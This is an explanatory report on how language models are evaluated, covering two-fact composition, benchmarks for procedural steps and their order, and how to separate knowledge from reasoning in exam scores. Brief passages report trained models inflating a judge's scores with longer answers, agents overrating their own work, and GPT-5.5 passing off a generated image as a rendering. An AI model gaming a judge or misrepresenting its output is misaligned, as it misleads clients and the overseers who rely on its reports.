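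The gap almost disappears when models can think before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly and, with thinking on, 96.8% of the joined ones. Without thinking, the gap was still large in January 2026. It was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, if that model also knew nearly all the single facts. The improvement since GPT-4 suggests that models released later in 2026 may do better.

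Gemini's score is less certain than the others because users cannot turn off its thinking. To discourage thinking, Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer, and he marked any response with visible thinking as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden thinking had greatly inflated the score.

The result also depends on which facts are tested, so a gap measured on one set of facts is not a fixed property of the model. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

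### Why the second step fails

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can usually recall two facts at once, but they seem to have trouble using a result they have not written down to look up another fact. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 89.0%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

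Biran and colleagues propose that the network identifies the bridge, Florence, too late. It has to identify Florence first and then retrieve the Arno in a later layer. If only the early layers store the fact about the Arno, the computation has already passed them by then. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge became readable around layer 9 on average when the final answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong.

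To test the idea, they copied the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there, which gave it a second chance to use the early layers. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token they chose, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. But a 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, and a question counted as fixed if any one of them worked. Some of the successes may therefore be luck, as can happen when a tester tries hundreds of wordings of a question.

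Late arrival cannot fully explain the failures with invented facts. As Balesni and colleagues point out, if facts were stored in random layers, the first fact would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, so the models should have got about half of the joined questions right. They also forced this order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still did no better than chance.

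A shortage of layers also doesn't easily explain why filler helps. At each layer, a token can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the layer below, so filler adds parallel computation but no further layers in sequence. Filler may instead make recall of the first fact faster or more reliable, since it also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with single facts.

Balesni and colleagues raised another possibility, that the bridge is in the wrong form. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" prepares the network to write "Hay", but the second lookup may need the numbers that the network computes when it reads "Hay". This would resemble Elhelo and colleagues' finding that some parameters serve only one question format.

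Shi tested this on models that had learned a new fact about someone, such as a change of citizenship, and then had to name the new country's head of state. Several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned in different ways, got 21% to 28% of these questions right in fill-in-the-blank form. Shi then replaced the numbers at the bridge with those the original model produced when given the new country's name, and the scores rose to 54% or 55%. Using the numbers for the old country or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 20%.

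Shi also added this target to the training, so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" would produce nearly the same numbers as the word "Japan". This raised Llama 3 8B's score on the half-invented test from 17% to 49%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the 67% it scored when the question named the bridge.

This training worked equally well on questions that described the bridge in words not used in training, so the model had not just learned one phrase as another name for Japan, which would have left only one fact to look up. The method also raised Qwen2.5-7B's joined score from 75% to 89% on facts it already knew. Timing still matters, because inserting the right numbers in a late layer did not help.

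Experiments with small networks suggest that a model also needs practice using a fact as the second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts, some of which also appeared in joined training questions. The network learned to answer new joined questions if their second fact had appeared in other joined questions, but it stayed near chance if it had seen that fact only by itself. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to convert it into output, so training on single facts never taught the upper layers to look anything up.

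Passing the text through the same layers twice solved the problem in that experiment, but not in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). That paper trained such "looped" networks to predict every token, as language models do, and not just the answers. The networks got almost none of the questions right if the bridge had not appeared in any training question that combined two facts. A new design that passed the bridge on as if it were an ordinary token did better, but its accuracy rose and then declined during training, even though it could still recall both facts.

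These explanations could all be true. The strongest evidence is for the explanation that the model holds the bridge in the wrong form, because Shi repaired many failures by changing only the bridge. All of the explanations would also account for why thinking helps. Once the model has written "Florence", it reads the word like any other input, starting from the first layer, and then only has to answer an ordinary single question.

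### What to control in a two-fact test

**Single-fact accuracy.** It helps to ask the single questions more than once, with the same thinking setting as the joined question. If the model is allowed to think only for the single questions, some of the gap in accuracy will come from recall rather than combining. It also helps to repeat the joined question with both facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) found that even this can be too hard for a small model. Eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens got only about 50% right, when guessing would give 33%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. A model that fails with both facts in the prompt has trouble combining facts in general, not just those stored in its parameters.

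To screen for shortcuts, testers can delete the first item from each question, then the first relation, and set aside any question that the model can still answer. Where possible, it also helps to pair facts from unrelated subjects, as Greenblatt did. Testers can also count the joined questions that the model gets right despite missing one of the single facts. If these are common, many of the other right answers may not involve the bridge either. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found such cases in multilingual questions. It also found the opposite failure, in which models answered both parts but not the whole question, at rates of up to 18%.

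**Guessing and lenient marking.** Researchers can estimate how often guessing succeeds by marking the model's answers against the answer keys of other questions with the same second relation and measuring the share that match. An answer that lists several names should not count as right just because one of them is correct. When Shi rejected answers that included wrong names, such as the bridge, alongside the correct one, the scores of three models on real facts fell from 51–54% to 30–37%.

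Evaluators should run the test once with thinking and once without, and report both gaps. Without thinking, they should limit the answer's length and reject any response that names the bridge before the answer. They should also give every model the same filler and repeated questions, because these can nearly double a score even when the model writes no reasoning.

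## Testing whether a model knows the steps of a complex task and their order

To plan a wedding in Italy, a person has to know the steps, such as booking a venue and sending invitations, and which steps must come before others. A language model may be able to list all the steps but not put them in the right order, just as it may recall two facts but fail to combine them.

*TaskLAMA* (Yuan, Kazemi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models know the steps of a complex task and their order. Like LAMA, after which it is named, it aimed to measure how much a model can supply from its parameters. Earlier systems had collected task steps from search logs, web pages or paid workers.

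LAMA is built from triples and TaskLAMA from task graphs, in which each step is a node with arrows to the steps that must come after it. Any order that follows the arrows is valid. The graph for making mayonnaise from eggs has nine steps, four of which can come in any order, so those four alone can be arranged in 24 ways. The model has to write the whole list of steps rather than fill in one missing word, and the tester has to compare that list with one that a person wrote.

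### How people wrote the reference graphs

Two datasets from 2021 already contained steps and their order. One of them, proScript, mostly covers simple activities, such as taking a shower after work. Some of its steps also belong to an imagined situation. For example, "take the elevator downstairs" is a step in meeting for lunch.

MSComplexTasks has harder tasks, taken from the logs of a to-do list application, but software extracted the steps from web pages and included some text that isn't a step, such as "Pin this to Pinterest" for painting a front door. Yuan and colleagues also found that 21% of the test tasks had a near-duplicate among the training tasks, such as "build a wooden privacy fence" and "build a wood privacy fence", and another 13% had a closely related training task. A model tuned on the training tasks could do well on this 34% of the test tasks by copying answers.

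TaskLAMA takes 711 task names from MSComplexTasks, without their steps, and adds 901 popular "how to" searches, for a total of 1,612 tasks. For each task, an annotator wrote down any assumptions, such as "in Italy" for a wedding or "grilled" for cooking lobster tails, and then listed the steps under those assumptions. Annotators could look things up but had to use their own words. Every step had to start with a verb, describe one action and make sense by itself, which ruled out steps like "put it on the grill".

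This produced 12,118 steps, an average of 7.5 per task. Other annotators then drew 11,105 arrows between the steps. Both groups had three rounds of training because early on some people copied search results and others arranged the steps in a single line even when the task allowed more than one order.

To avoid the leak in MSComplexTasks, the researchers grouped the tasks into 621 clusters by similar wording and assigned each whole cluster to training, validation or testing. All the fence-building tasks would therefore be in the same split. The test set has 478 tasks.

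### Matching steps one to one

A model may write "Reserve a location" where the reference has "Book a venue", so Yuan and colleagues compare the meanings of steps rather than their wording. A sentence encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each step into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the steps mean nearly the same thing.

Earlier researchers had paired each step with whichever step in the other list was most similar, and several steps could share the same partner:

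precision = sum of the best similarities of the generated steps / number of generated steps

recall = sum of the best similarities of the reference steps / number of reference steps

Yuan and colleagues show with a small example that a model can raise its precision by repeating a step. Suppose the reference has two steps. Model A writes two steps, one of which has a similarity of 0.6 to the first reference step, and all other similarities are zero. Its precision is (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3, and its recall is also 0.3. Model B writes the same two steps plus a near-copy of the step that scored 0.6. Its recall is still 0.3, but its precision rises to (0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.4.

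Their solution is Hungarian matching, an algorithm that gives each step at most one partner and picks the pairs with the highest total similarity. The near-copy then earns nothing but still counts as a generated step, so model B's precision falls to 0.6 / 3 = 0.2:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, either method | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B, shared partners | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
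| Model B, one-to-one matching | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

F2 is a variant of F1 that gives recall twice the weight of precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The researchers report this measure because a step missing from the reference may still be useful, so extra steps should lower the score less than omitted ones. They also report a relaxed matching in which one step can match two others, since "add salt and pepper" covers both "add salt" and "add pepper".

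Three separate scores evaluate the arrows. For each matched pair of steps, the in-degree score compares the wording of the steps immediately before them, and the out-degree score compares the wording of the steps immediately after. Step proximity combines both groups and ignores direction, so reversing every arrow in a plan would not lower this score. All three scores fall when the model's steps match the reference badly, even if the model has put them in a sensible order.

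### Repeating the task's name scores 34.6

Yuan and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, and ran each experiment once because of the cost. This table gives F1 for matched steps and for Rouge-2, which counts the two-word sequences that the generated and reference texts share:

| Method | Matched steps | Two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the task's name | 34.6 | 1.7 |
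| List searches that people make together | 34.8 | 2.7 |
| PaLM with ten solved examples | 40.1 | 10.0 |
| PaLM with a tuned prompt | 43.6 | 13.2 |
| PaLM with a tuned prompt, best of several lists | 43.8 | 13.4 |

A list that only repeats "plan a wedding" names none of the steps, yet it scores 34.6 on matched steps because the encoder assigns some similarity to any two phrases about weddings. PaLM's score of 40.1 is 5.5 points higher than that, so it does not mean that PaLM knew 40% of the steps.

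The size of PaLM's lead also depends on the measure. The researchers report that, on the same lists, prompting beat the best simple baseline by 15% when measured by matched steps and by 280% when measured by two-word sequences. Two-word sequences have a low floor, but they penalise a model for wording such as "reserve a location". A tester should report the floor for each measure and estimate a ceiling by having a second person write steps for some of the tasks and scoring those against the first person's. A score of 40.1 is respectable if two people typically score 50 against each other, but poor if they score 80.

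Combining several lists from PaLM raised recall from 40.9 to 51.0 but lowered precision from 41.9 to 28.0. The higher recall shows that the model could produce relevant steps that a single list left out. F1 fell, while F2, which gives more weight to recall, rose, so the better method depends on how much the user minds extra steps.

PaLM also did better on every measure when the prompt included the annotator's assumption, such as "in Italy". This suggests that it adapted its steps to the situation. However, some of the gain may come from simply repeating words in the assumption, because the reference steps probably mention Italy too. Scoring a baseline that only repeats the task's name and the assumption would show how much.

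### Worse than always saying no

To test order separately from the choice of steps, Yuan and colleagues gave PaLM pairs of steps from the reference graphs and asked whether it should do one before the other:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 53.8% |
| PaLM with ten solved examples | 47.5% |
| The same, with reasoning before the answer | 49.6% |
| PaLM with a tuned prompt | 78.6% |

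With ordinary prompting, PaLM scored 47.5%, worse than a program that never reports a dependency. Always answering "yes" would have scored 46.2%, and answering at random would have scored about 50%. PaLM's score is therefore close to what we would expect from a model that says yes to nearly everything or from one that guesses. Testers should report accuracy separately for dependent and independent pairs, because overall accuracy can't distinguish these two behaviors.

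PaLM listed steps in a reasonable order but could not reliably answer yes-or-no questions about that order. Using the order of its lists as the task graph gave an in-degree score of 18.3. Building the graph from its answers about each pair of steps gave 13.6 with ordinary prompting and 18.0 with the tuned prompt. The OLMo models similarly could produce a fact in one format but not in another. However, a list cannot show that two steps are independent.

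### Whether tuning brought out the knowledge or taught it

The tuned prompt works like OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues used for single facts, but with ten adjustable embeddings. Yuan and colleagues concluded that language models do not show an understanding of order without some tuning.

PaLM may have already stored the knowledge, and the tuned prompt brought it out. Three facts support this interpretation: the model's parameters did not change, the test tasks came from different clusters than the training tasks, and PaLM was already listing steps in a sensible order.

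On the other reading, the training taught PaLM how to answer. A few general rules would help a lot, for example that people buy materials before using them and clean up last. These rules also apply to tasks outside the training set, so splitting the tasks by cluster does not rule out their influence. The same dispute arose over OptiPrompt.

The tuning may also have clarified what the question meant. "Should I choose the flowers before sending the invitations?" can be a request for advice or a question about what is possible, and ten examples may not show which is meant. If the tuning resolved this ambiguity, that would count as bringing out stored knowledge.

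Two controls used for trained prompts on single facts would help to separate these explanations: a copy of the model with random parameters, and a simple classifier. In this test, the classifier would receive pairs of steps but not the task they belong to.

Later results suggest that models store much of this knowledge. In *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (2024), Lin, La Malfa and colleagues prompted GPT-4, without any tuning, to draw the dependencies between steps in tasks from proScript. On one part of the dataset, GPT-4's F1 was 89.8, compared with 89.3 for people. On another part, with less familiar kinds of task, GPT-4 scored 85.6 and people again scored 89.3. But proScript's tasks are simpler than TaskLAMA's, and they had been public for long enough that GPT-4 may have trained on them.

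Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute more directly in *How2Everything*, using whole procedures. They took copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from different points in its original training and gave each the same further training in writing procedures. The reinforcement learning stage added 3.6 points for a copy taken 10% of the way through the original training and 20.3 points for the finished model. If this stage had mainly taught the expected format, the early copy should have gained about as much as the finished model. The result suggests that the further training drew on what the model had already learned, although a more capable model may also learn new things faster.

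### Tasks with more than one good plan

Each TaskLAMA task has a single reference graph, but there are many ways to do a task such as planning a wedding. If a model's first step is to hire a wedding planner, much of the reference list no longer applies, and the model scores badly for a sensible suggestion. Written assumptions prevent some, but not all, of these mismatches, for example by specifying whether a burger is made on a charcoal grill or in an air fryer.

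Yuan and colleagues list three limitations of the test. First, two people with the same plan may describe it in different detail. "Arrange the catering" could be one step or five. Second, real tasks branch, but the reference graphs do not. For example, what the couple does after asking for a date depends on whether the venue is free. Third, similarity of wording is a poor guide to whether one step implies another. "Pay the deposit on the villa" implies that the couple has chosen a venue, but its wording is not much like "Choose a venue".

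A low score can mean that the model does not know how to do the task or that it knows a different way to do it. Scoring the model against the closest of several reference plans would help distinguish the two. Later researchers have mostly instead given the model a fixed set of steps and asked only about their order, or had a judge decide whether a freely written plan would work.

### Asking about the order of given steps

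*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses 57 recipes in which people had already marked which steps depend on earlier ones. It contains 2,840 questions of the form "Must step 8 happen before step 10?", and the correct answer is yes for half of them and no for the other half. When the models gave only an answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average F1, at 0.60. Guessing would score about 0.50.

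GPT-4o scored 0.49. It identified 92% of the real dependencies but only 19% of the independent pairs, so it predicted a dependency for most pairs. The same bias could explain PaLM's score on TaskLAMA. However, in a sample of 50 wrong answers that GPT-4o had explained, the most common error was missing an indirect dependency. For example, it missed that cooling a shortcake depends on mixing the flour, with baking as the step between them.

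Asking GPT-4o to answer and then explain raised its score to 0.70, while asking it to reason before answering raised it only to 0.60. The explanation came after the answer, so the request itself must have changed how the model answered. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80.

Lal and colleagues also measured consistency by swapping two independent steps in the recipe and repeating the question with the same step numbers. The right answer is no both times. But a model that relied only on the step numbers, and always answered that step 12 depends on step 7, would also count as consistent, despite being wrong both times. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model on this check, at 84%, and one of the least accurate.

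One of the paper's published examples of independent steps is doubtful. The steps are "beat cream until it begins to thicken" and "Add sugar; beat until stiff peaks form". The answer key labels them independent on the grounds that the sugar goes into the dough, but stiff peaks form in beaten cream, not dough. A model that labelled the second step as dependent on the first would probably be right, but the test would mark it wrong. Some of the apparent bias towards judging steps dependent may therefore come from errors in the answer key, though one example does not show how common they are.

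A "no" is also ambiguous in this format, because it can mean either that the steps are independent or that they belong in the opposite order. *MATEO* (2026) avoids this by asking three questions about each pair: whether step A must come before step B, whether it must come after, and whether the two can happen in parallel.

Lin and colleagues' AsyncHow tests whether a model can plan tasks in which some steps can overlap. For each of about 1,600 tasks, the model receives the steps, the time each one takes and the rules about their order. It has to work out the shortest possible time for the whole task, assuming unlimited helpers. Suppose making pizza dough takes 20 minutes, rolling it out 5, chopping the toppings 10, heating the oven 15 and baking 12. The dough must be made before it is rolled, and everything else must be finished before the baking starts. The steps add up to 62 minutes, but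 helpers can chop the toppings and heat the oven while someone makes and rolls the dough. The shortest time is therefore 20 + 5 + 12 = 37 minutes, which is the length of the longest path through the task graph.

GPT-4 got 13.0% of these problems right with no examples and 65.7% with three worked examples. When the prompt also told it to write out the graph before calculating, it got 77.7% right. Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. Since the prompt states the order of the steps, the test measures whether a model can apply that order, not whether it has stored it. GPT-4 drew the dependencies in proScript about as well as people did, but without help it usually failed to use a given set of dependencies to add up the time.

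### Restoring a shuffled procedure

In October 2026, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, in *StepBench*, tested 12 models on 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks. They set several kinds of question about each procedure, so that a tester can see what a model finds difficult when the subject matter stays the same. These are the results for three of the models:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
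|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | 78.2% | 26.3% |
| Find the step that does not belong | 66.5% | 71.1% | 48.0% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% | 50.4% |
| Write the whole procedure | 92.1% | 84.5% | 53.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of only 63.0% of the shuffled procedures, and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. But when it wrote whole procedures itself, a judge found nothing seriously wrong with 92.1% of them. The gap is partly because the ordering test counts a procedure as wrong if even one pair of steps is out of place, including steps that a person could do in either order. Someone who knew how to make mayonnaise but ordered the four interchangeable steps at random would match the reference once in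 24 tries on average. Longer procedures have more room for such differences.

Faulty references will also have cost the models some points. When three people checked each of 200 procedures, the majority approved 81.5%.

A score that gives partial credit is more informative here. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6 overall and 76.6 on the longest procedures on a measure of how many changes it would take to turn the model's order into the reference order, so most of its mistakes were small. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) uses several measures of this kind for shuffled recipes. But partial credit still penalises swapping steps whose order doesn't matter. A task graph avoids this by accepting any order that respects the arrows. A tester who can't do both should probably add arrows to existing procedures rather than collect more procedures.

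The results also show that one of these tasks cannot replace the others. Cohere's Command A and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote sound procedures about equally often, 67.4% and 66.2% of the time. But Command A chose the right missing step 59.1% of the time, while Qwen3 did so only 24.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Letting a model think first had mixed effects. It improved another Qwen3 model's choice of missing steps by 13 points, but Cohere's reasoning version of Command A did 15 points worse than the ordinary version.

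### Judging a procedure by whether it would work

Writing instructions is useful in its own right. About 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for how-to advice, according to research Chang and colleagues cite. Their test, How2Bench, has 7,000 tasks on 14 topics, drawn from 351,000 procedures they extracted from web pages. To limit the number of good answers, they tell the model what materials to use and how many steps to write.

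A judge then looks for critical failures, which are faults serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable. One task is to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The model's procedure notifies the co-owners and completes the sale, but it has a critical failure because it omits the 30 days that the reference gives them to make an offer. A different message on the card in a gift-giving procedure does not count as a critical failure. The score is the share of procedures without any critical failure, so a procedure with one serious omission fails however many of its other steps match the reference. On TaskLAMA's measures, one missing step out of eight would lower the score only slightly.

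People do not always agree on what is critical. When Chang and colleagues compared each annotator with the others, agreement ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. This was after a pilot round in which many annotators had marked every difference from the reference as a failure. For the full test, the researchers used a small model trained on GPT-5's verdicts as the judge. The small model agreed with the majority of annotators 80.5% of the time.

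A model can also learn to raise its score from the judge without writing better procedures. Chang and colleagues trained three small models with a reward for procedures that passed, and the models' scores rose by 10 to 13 points. When they removed a second reward that kept the length close to the reference, the models wrote procedures up to 53% longer and got much larger apparent gains. Comparisons of models that use such a judge should therefore also compare the lengths of their answers.

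Another worry is that a model may simply recite a web page. To test this, the researchers gave OLMo 3 additional training that included certain pages up to ten times. They measured how well the models had learned the text by its perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token perfectly:

| Times the model saw the page | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the page (7 billion parameters) | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
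| Procedures without a critical failure | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |

After ten exposures to the page, the model could almost reproduce it, but it was hardly better at writing the procedure when given only the goal. Allen-Zhu and Li had found much the same with memorised biographies.

Rahmani and colleagues tested for memorisation with 214 wikiHow procedures from articles created in 2026. After adjusting for topic and length, they found that scores for choosing steps and finding wrong ones fell by at most 1.4 points on average. The score for restoring the order fell by 8.3 points, and the share of whole procedures that passed fell by 16.2 points. They emphasise that the multiple-choice scores and the models' rankings were stable, but a 16-point drop is considerable. The models may have remembered older articles, or the newer articles may cover subjects, such as recent software,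 that the models had learned less about. In either case, a score on old procedures overstates how well a model will explain something new.

The pass rates depend on the judge. On 200 plans that people had also marked, the judge in *StepBench* passed 84.8% of the sound plans and 19.8% of the flawed ones. If it were equally accurate on GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures, it would pass only about 85% of them even if all were sound, but it passed 92.1%. Unless chance in the sample of 200 explains the gap, the judge's accuracy was different on these procedures. The model may write so clearly that the judge rarely rejects a sound plan by mistake, or the flaws in its procedures may be harder to spot. To find out, people would have to check a sample of the model's procedures.

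### From written plans to finished work

Nobody carried out the procedures in any of these tests. Chang and colleagues distinguish procedures that a model describes from procedures whose correctness depends on executing them. A sound description is usually necessary for success, but a model may still be unable to carry out what it has described.

*LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning with language models, reports that plans obtained by simple prompting often fail when an agent executes them. Researchers using VirtualHome, a simulation of household chores, report separately how well a plan does and whether the simulator can run it. The best system in the survey had a success rate of 68%, while 82% of its plans would run, so a substantial share of its plans ran but did not complete the task. These results date from 2024 or earlier and come from a simplified household.

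The newer *StepBench* found that the models that were best at restoring the order of steps also tended to write the best procedures. The rank correlation was 0.96 across 14 versions of the 12 models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is weak evidence, because both scores come from written tests and larger models generally do better on everything. The two scores also diverge for some models. The smallest Qwen3 model was slightly better than its sister model at restoring the order (38.0% against 35.2%) but wrote far fewer sound procedures (11.2% against 57.3%).

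*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents, which are models that can operate a computer, can produce finished work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files. People then compare what it delivers with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

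In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 41.3% for that model, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The best result thus rose from six projects to 99 in just over a year. Because there are only 240 projects, the margin of error on the 41.3% figure is about six percentage points either way.

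Both the models and their working conditions improved over this period. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out, because agents tended to overrate their own results. These changes are a form of elicitation, applied here to work instead of facts, and it is unknown how much of the rise they explain.

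An automated judge would have overstated that progress. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models. On two newer models it accepted too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Automated judges of written procedures may also become too lenient as models improve, so testers should recheck them with each new generation of models.

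In one of these projects, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the three-dimensional model, which was crude and malformed. GPT-5.5 could no doubt have listed the steps: draw the plan, model the room, add the materials, render the picture. It failed in carrying them out, which a test of written procedures would have missed.

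Length also affects plans and finished work differently. In How2Bench, models do worse on procedures with more steps. In *StepBench*, longer procedures are harder to put back in order, though not always harder to check for a wrong step. In the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, so the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. Agents took minutes to finish some drawing and programming jobs that would take a person hours, but failed at other kinds of work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

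The projects are also well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Planning a wedding in Italy involves negotiating with a venue, a caterer and two families, so it could appear in TaskLAMA but not in the Remote Labor Index.

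## Separating knowledge from reasoning in benchmark scores

When people reject an agent's work in the Remote Labor Index, the rejection does not show whether the agent lacked a fact or failed to apply one. Exam scores have the same limitation. To find the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, a model has to recall the gas law, insert the numbers and calculate. It scores zero whether it forgets the law or makes an arithmetic mistake.

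Averaging over many questions does not separate knowledge from reasoning. Suppose every question on an exam needs both facts and reasoning. Model A recalls the facts for 95% of the questions and, when it has them, reasons correctly 63% of the time, while model B recalls the facts for 63% and reasons correctly 95% of the time. Both score about 60%, but a perfect search tool would raise model B's score to 95% and model A's to only 63%.

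With a two-fact question, a tester can ask for each fact separately. This is harder with an exam question, which may depend on many facts that nobody has listed. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to separate knowledge from reasoning.

### What the MMLU total measures

MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and gives each model a single percentage score. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 open models' answers to all the questions. They conclude that the score mainly measures how well a model retrieves facts.

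Their method was item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance.

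Paquin and Jain used MMLU's own division between science and mathematics subjects (STEM) and all the others, rather than sorting the questions into retrieval and reasoning. They assumed that STEM questions generally need more reasoning. They acknowledge that the division is imperfect, since college biology is in the STEM group but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is in the other group. About 78% of the questions are outside STEM, so the overall score would follow the non-STEM score more closely whatever the two groups measured.

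The two groups also measure nearly the same thing. Paquin and Jain estimated a separate ability for each group, and the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so one accounts for about 93% of the variation in the other. The clearest exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, which did better on STEM than on the other subjects.

Choosing a model for science by its total score could still be a mistake. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 outside STEM, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM. However, Paquin and Jain found that the top 50 changed about as much when they replaced the 19 STEM subjects with random groups of whole subjects, so the changes may come from using fewer subjects and have nothing to do with reasoning.

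Paquin and Jain also measured nine features of each question's wording, such as how many names it contains and how long a chain of reasoning it suggests. Together these explained only 3.6% of the differences in difficulty. The features seemed to affect difficulty differently in the two groups, but the strictest test of all nine gave p = 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The proportion of names was the only feature whose effect clearly differed by itself. STEM questions with a higher proportion of names were harder, while names made no difference in the other questions.

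The audit therefore shows that the total is mostly a non-STEM score and that the two groups are not quite interchangeable. It does not establish that the total measures retrieval more than reasoning. Paquin and Jain cite older, more direct evidence from the paper that introduced MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. In that paper, step-by-step prompting did not help on MMLU, and sometimes hurt, but gave large gains on MMLU-Pro. This evidence is still indirect, because reasoning step by step can also help a model recall facts.

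One of the audit's checks is useful for any multiple-choice test. Paquin and Jain tested whether stronger models lose more accuracy than weaker ones as questions require longer reasoning. They first found a strong correlation of −0.77, but simulated answers from models with no such tendency gave −0.90. A weak model already scoring near the 25% expected from guessing can't drop much further, so a stronger model appears to lose more. After they included guessing in the formula, only a small effect remained.

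### Sorting questions by what they require

A tester can label each question by whether it mainly requires knowledge or reasoning, rather than relying on its subject. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 biomedical tests in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. They trained a small language model on questions that experts had labelled, then used it to sort the rest. It classed 32.8% of them as reasoning-heavy.

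One knowledge-heavy question asks which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock. A reasoning-heavy one describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, with small pupils, and the model has to choose the best treatment.

The classifier agreed with the experts' labels on 81% of 100 questions it had not seen, half of each kind. A medical expert agreed with those labels on 79% of the same questions, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself. The 32.8% share is therefore a rough estimate. If the classifier mislabels 19% of each kind, the true share is about 22%. In a second check, on questions from the other tests, an expert disagreed with 15% of the classifier's labels. If 15% of the labels in each group are wrong, the true share is about 38%.

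These are some of the scores:

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 56.9% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions, but the gap does not measure reasoning alone. The mechanic's symptoms suggest poisoning by an organophosphate pesticide, and the standard treatment is atropine. A model that has not stored these facts will fail the question however well it reasons. Reasoning-heavy questions are also much longer. A rule based only on word count reproduced 72% of the labels, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of reading long questions.

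Step-by-step prompting raised Llama's score by 8.5 points on the knowledge-heavy questions and by only 4.7 on the others. This fits the evidence that thinking also aids recall. If thinking mainly helped with reasoning, and the labels cleanly separated recall from reasoning, we would expect the larger gain on the other questions.

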